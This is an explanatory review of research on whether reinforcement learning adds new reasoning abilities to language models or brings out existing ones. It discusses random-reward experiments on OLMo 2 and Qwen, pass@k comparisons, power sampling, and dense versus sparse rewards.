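These runs also give some evidence on whether any random change to a model's parameters would produce the gains. The researchers froze OLMo 2's original parameters and trained a small set of added ones. Without the instruction, accuracy hardly moved, even though the added parameters changed slightly more than they did with it. This comparison is rough because the measure of change covers only part of the added parameters. But it suggests that, for this checkpoint, the gains depended on what the model was writing when the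 updates were made, and not only on the size of the change.

Clipping seems unlikely to be essential here. In an earlier set of 55 runs, the researchers saw gains even though no token's probability ratio left the clipping range.

Mao and colleagues report that the contrast between random tokens with and without the instruction also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also describe work by Clay and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards. The model improved when trained on mathematics prompts, but when trained on prompts from general conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.

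### Other skills and other models

The timing of the stages depends on the skill. Mao and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on questions about invented people, such as where someone's teacher lives, with all the necessary facts in the prompt. For a checkpoint with 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy on these questions from 3.0% to about 97%, but the same checkpoint could barely improve at arithmetic.

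Training with random rewards lowered the mean score on this skill at all four mid-training checkpoints, by about 7 to 37 points from starting scores between 46.5% and 66.0%. Only 5 of the 32 runs ended above their starting score, although the best runs reached about 80% at three of the four checkpoints. The researchers report that random rewards again worked better at later checkpoints.

On a set of short programming problems, random rewards never raised a pretraining checkpoint above 1.5%. The best runs reached between 14.5% and 19.0% at three of the four mid-training checkpoints, but only 1.0% at the fourth. Most individual runs stayed near zero.

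Two other models developed in roughly the same order on arithmetic. For OLMo 3 7B, correct rewards worked by the end of pretraining, but random rewards lowered the average at that point and early in mid-training. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the average from 30.0% to 47.7%, and the best of eight runs reached 90.0%. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached 54% and 78% with correct rewards at its last tested checkpoint, but never more than 7.5% with random rewards.

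This helps reconcile the study with Shao and colleagues' finding that spurious rewards did little for OLMo 2. At the last checkpoint of OLMo 2's mid-training, the one closest to the finished model, random rewards lowered the mean arithmetic score. An experiment with only a few runs per model could easily miss the rare large gains.

Supervised training gave a similar order of development. The researchers compared training on worked solutions with training on the same solutions with every number hidden, which teaches the form of a solution but not the calculation. Full solutions started to help at earlier pretraining checkpoints, while solutions without numbers helped most at later ones. This hints that late checkpoints need only a little training toward the right form. The comparison is rough because the researchers recovered the scores from an old figure and had no results for individual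 runs.

### Changing a model's habits beforehand

If earlier learning determines how a model responds, changing that learning should change the result. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on the number puzzle Countdown, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers also checked whether the models divided a problem into smaller goals or worked backward from the target.

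They then briefly trained Llama on example solutions that displayed these habits. Afterward, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the habits evidently mattered more than correct answers. Further pretraining Llama on mathematical text chosen for the same habits also brought its improvement from reinforcement learning close to Qwen's.

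*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It gives Llama base models a mid-training stage of 200 billion tokens, followed by 20 billion tokens with more emphasis on step-by-step solutions. After reinforcement learning, the resulting models largely closed the performance gap with Qwen2.5. Higher-quality mathematical text improved results, and adding questions with worked answers helped further. Training on very long solutions made the models reason at greater length but could also make reinforcement learning unstable.

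These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than comparisons between finished models, because the researchers changed Llama's preparation themselves. But both studies rewarded correct answers during reinforcement learning, so they show only that preparation can make a Llama model respond to accurate rewards as Qwen does, which corresponds to the "receptive" stage in OLMo 2. Training the same prepared models with coin-flip rewards, over many seeds, would show whether preparation also explains Qwen's unusual response to random rewards.

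## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so when a model improves after training on them, whatever it needed must have been in its parameters or in the prompts. Many researchers take this as support for elicitation, the view that reinforcement learning makes a model reliably use abilities it already had. The argument is sound for random rewards, but correct rewards carry information about the answers, so their effect has to be tested separately. The evidence on correct rewards suggests that short training runs on mathematics mostly make existing solutions more frequent. It doesn't rule out new abilities, and it is only weak evidence about long training on more complicated tasks.

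### Why a coin flip can't point to the right answer

Mao and colleagues state the first step of the argument as a theorem in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Let X_t be the problem at training step t, C_t whether the model's response is correct, R_t the reward, and H_t everything that happened earlier in training. If R_t is 1 with a fixed probability, independently of the problem, the response and the history, then

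$$I(R_t;\,C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the reward reduces uncertainty about whether the response is correct. A ground-truth reward removes all of this uncertainty and a coin-flip reward removes none. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, each ground-truth reward carries −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75, or about 0.81 bits.

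The theorem also covers the whole training run. Suppose someone replaces the answer key with a false one that gives 7 for every problem. If coin flips set the rewards and nobody uses the key to choose problems or decide when to stop, the same random draws produce the same responses, rewards and updates at every step, and the false key changes only the score that the researchers measure.

Picking the best of several runs does use the answer key. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information, or 3 bits for eight runs. This limit is only weakly reassuring, because one bit is enough to choose an excellent model over a useless one.

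Random updates still depend on the model and the prompts. Without clipping, the average update is zero, but its covariance (how widely it spreads in each direction) is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g\mid\theta,x)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x)$$

where ĝ is the gradient estimated from a group of G rollouts for prompt x. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each small change to the parameters would alter the model's responses to x. Random training therefore moves a model mainly in directions that change how it responds to its training prompts. This fits the previous section's finding that random rewards hardly affected arithmetic when the prompts contained no instruction to solve a problem.

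### What the theorem implies

The model writes its own responses, so apart from the rewards, training draws only on its initial parameters, the prompts and chance. Any mathematical knowledge behind the gains must therefore have come from the parameters or the prompts.

This claim is weaker than saying that the model could already solve the problems. The prompt already contains the answer to a mathematics problem in the information-theoretic sense, because the answer follows from the question. But the model may lack a way to work it out, and random updates could in principle assemble one from parts. Mao and colleagues therefore say their result doesn't show that the starting model had a complete, successful procedure. They also concede that the mechanism may be superficial. For example, training may make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

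The word "elicitation" also covers different kinds of gains. A memorised answer helps only with a problem the model has already seen. A habit of boxing answers helps when a program extracts the answer from a box, but matters little to a person who can read the answer without one. A strategy such as code reasoning can help with new problems. Each of these raises a score on MATH-500, and random updates could strengthen any of them.

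Random rewards can also weaken a useful habit. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. By step 400, its accuracy on grade-school word problems had fallen from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following had fallen by only 2 or 3 points. The model's entropy decreased slightly, so it became more certain as its mathematics got worse.

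The argument doesn't extend to correct rewards. Even if a model improves with rewards that carry no information about correct answers, correct rewards may still teach it something. A run of 300 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step produces 307,200 rewards, which could carry up to 307,200 bits, or about 38 kilobytes, of information about correct answers. Training might use that information to build a new ability or only to choose among existing behaviors.

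### Giving the base model more attempts

If correct rewards only make existing solutions more frequent, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of these models that other groups had trained by rewarding correct answers. Base and trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

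The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The same thing happened on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model reaches only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

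Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off develop during one training run. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model ever solved. This overlap is more direct evidence than the curves, which could cross even if the two models solved different problems. Loss of variety explains only part of the narrower coverage. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts when Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until the two models' entropy matched.

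The main weakness of this test is that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models solved in less than 5% of attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case for the base model. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

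Their perplexity measurements are less convincing. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more probable of its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that those solutions were already among the base model's likely outputs. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when a solution depends on a few tokens that the base model would rarely choose. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which the base model gives 990 a probability of 0.95 and the other 10 a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is only about 1.10, yet the base model would choose all ten unlikely tokens about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

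The test can detect an expanded range of abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that learning from a stronger model adds reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning doesn't. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, correct rewards took a model past its own best of 16 attempts. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the base model often catches up only after many more attempts.

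The training also falls well short of bringing out all of the base model's existing abilities. For six algorithms, Yue and colleagues measured how far the trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell below the base model's pass@256. On new problems of the type used in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six.

### Getting similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's probabilities, sharpening them directly should produce a similar gain. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which, like the inference-only method of lowering entropy, leaves the parameters unchanged. Power sampling is designed to draw each whole response x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of x and α is 4.

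Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a first token A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, while a first token B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/4, A has a weight of 0.4⁴ and B has a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model starts with B about 84% of the time. Under power sampling, A's weight is still 0.4⁴ but B's is three times 0.2⁴, so the model starts with A about 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution over one that leads to several less likely solutions.

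Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. Ten times, the algorithm then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version x′ in place of the current version x with probability

$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

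where q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The model then writes the next block. No answer key or other outside judge takes part. For a typical MATH-500 solution, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table compares it with GRPO training on correct answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and Phi-3.5-mini is a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft.

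| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
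| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gives the two Qwen models 86% to 87% of the gain from training. It also preserves variety. With several attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more of MATH-500 with power sampling than after GRPO. With many attempts, power sampling matched the base model with ordinary sampling.

Lowering the temperature alone produces much of this gain. On MATH-500, it raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, compared with 28.9 for GRPO. Without reinforcement learning, the same model scores about 72% when the prompt contains only the question, so power sampling may partly be correcting for an unsuitable prompt. The Phi comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

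Later methods made the procedure faster without raising its accuracy much. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reduces the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate the revisions where the model is uncertain. They reach 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report speedups of up to 12.6 times.

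### Where sharpening falls short

Power sampling helped much less in a later test that compared it with stronger training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained two Qwen3 base models and Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, then applied power sampling to the same models without that training. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 with power sampling, 10.0% with standard sampling and 23.1% after training.

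Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Zhang, Lu and colleagues already used a temperature of 0.6 for standard sampling. If Karan and Du's gains are measured from their own low-temperature scores, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the training gain for the two Qwen models instead of 86% to 87%.

The sampler may also have worked badly on long solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten revisions per block, so each block had 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more revisions. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The result therefore shows a limit of this sampler, and a more accurate one might recover more of the gain.

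A second experiment, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the system used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

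One of these problems is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one set of 67 pairs and another of 51. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. In the example that Zhang, Lu and colleagues print, the base model misses this overlap, while the trained model and the combined system check for it.

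The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered about 35% of the gain from training. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule after certain formulas, rather than where the trained model would have put it, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. About three quarters of the text replacements that Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, so the useful changes weren't limited to a few conspicuous words.

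The next table shows how the models compare over many attempts at the 120 problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, base with trained model's tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
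| Qwen3-8B, base with trained model's tokens | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The base and trained models again converge by k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combined system does better than either, which suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@k curve indicates. For Qwen3-4B, the combined system's lead over the trained model is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could still be due to chance. Guessing may also contribute to every score at k = 256. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions that were unavailable to the base model. The base model could write 96% of a successful solution but needed help with the rest.

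### Evidence for new abilities

Counting only correct final answers may be the wrong way to measure reasoning ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which scores the chain of thought (the written reasoning) as well as the answer. The paper argues that rewarding correct answers also promotes correct reasoning, even though the reward never checks the reasoning. This is plausible because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20%, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.2, so training favours sound reasoning.

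Such a measure is only as reliable as whoever or whatever judges the reasoning. An improvement on it also wouldn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, because the base model may already reason soundly in some of its attempts. The solutions Yue and colleagues checked by hand suggest that it often does, at least on those problems.

Other researchers argue that the training has been too short or badly organised. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued for longer training in *ProRL* (2025), whose subtitle claims that it "expands reasoning boundaries". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for presenting training problems in a planned order, called a curriculum. Longer training alone may not be enough, since pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues' training run continued.

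The strongest evidence for either claim would be a trained model that regularly solves problems the base model never solves. Even this evidence would depend on how many attempts the base model was given. If a base model fails 256 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Raising that chance from 1% to 90% would count as elicitation under a strict definition, although in practice the model would have gone from nearly useless to reliable on that problem.

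Clay and colleagues varied how likely the model was to succeed before training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same AIME problem about pairs of whole numbers, using two kinds of reward. The sparse reward depended only on the final answer. For the dense reward, another language model also gave partial credit for reaching any of five steps in the known solution. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that were correct.

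| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Training on the correct solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Training to suppress the correct solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits seen in other studies come from sparse rewards, and that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours almost absent from the base model. The gap between 10.2% and 92.2% is large, but the unprepared model already had a 3.9% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, so it would solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure, it already had the ability. The model that started at zero never produced the right answer, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned some of the intermediate steps.

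The dense reward also supplied much of what the model had to learn, because its five steps came from the solution. In a simpler experiment with the same feature, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular line from a film. The dense version rewarded text for matching the line more closely, letter by letter. Qwen3-1.7B produced the line 0.5% of the time before training, 10% after training with the sparse reward and nearly 50% with the dense one. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model much more when the reward contains more information. These results don't show that it can do the same when a program checks only the final answer, as in most of the mathematics experiments.

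### Small runs and large ones

The experiments on both sides are small compared with those at the leading AI companies. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues selected their main model at step 460. Most of the models have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are math problems with short answers.

Nathan Lambert, writing for Interconnects in 2025, argued that elicitation, or bringing out abilities a model already has, describes small training runs better than large ones. He thought it explained most of what reinforcement learning did until OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that searched for information in ways he had not seen in earlier language models. He guessed that training after pretraining took 1% to 3% of the total computation for o1, o3's predecessor, and 10% to 30% for o3, probably near the lower end, but said he had no evidence for these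 figures.

Lambert also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who points out that reinforcement learning taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human. Douglas sees nothing in the method that would prevent a language model from gaining new knowledge the same way, given enough computation and a clean reward signal. The game results show that reinforcement learning can create abilities, but not how much training a language model would need or whether a reward based only on the final answer is informative enough.

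The 2026 experiments don't test Lambert's claim. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Clay and colleagues' reasoning experiment used only one problem. Yue and colleagues explicitly leave open whether more training could take a model past its base version. A direct test would follow one model through a much longer training run and measure pass@k throughout on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

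### Tasks with tools and many steps

Tasks that involve tools differ even more from these experiments. A model that searches the web or runs a program receives information that was in neither its parameters nor its original prompt. The coin-flip argument depends on the model having no such source of information, so it would need to be reworked to apply to training with tools.

Long tasks also make it harder to distinguish eliciting an ability from adding one. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 99%, which might be pure elicitation, raises the completion rate to about 61%. With 1,000 steps at 90% each, the chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so no feasible number of attempts would reveal the ability in the base model.

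Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might give a model experience it could not generate by itself. They did not include such training in their experiments, and neither did Zhang, Lu and colleagues or Clay and colleagues. It is not known whether long reinforcement learning on interactive tasks mostly makes a model more reliable at familiar steps or also teaches it steps it could not have taken before.
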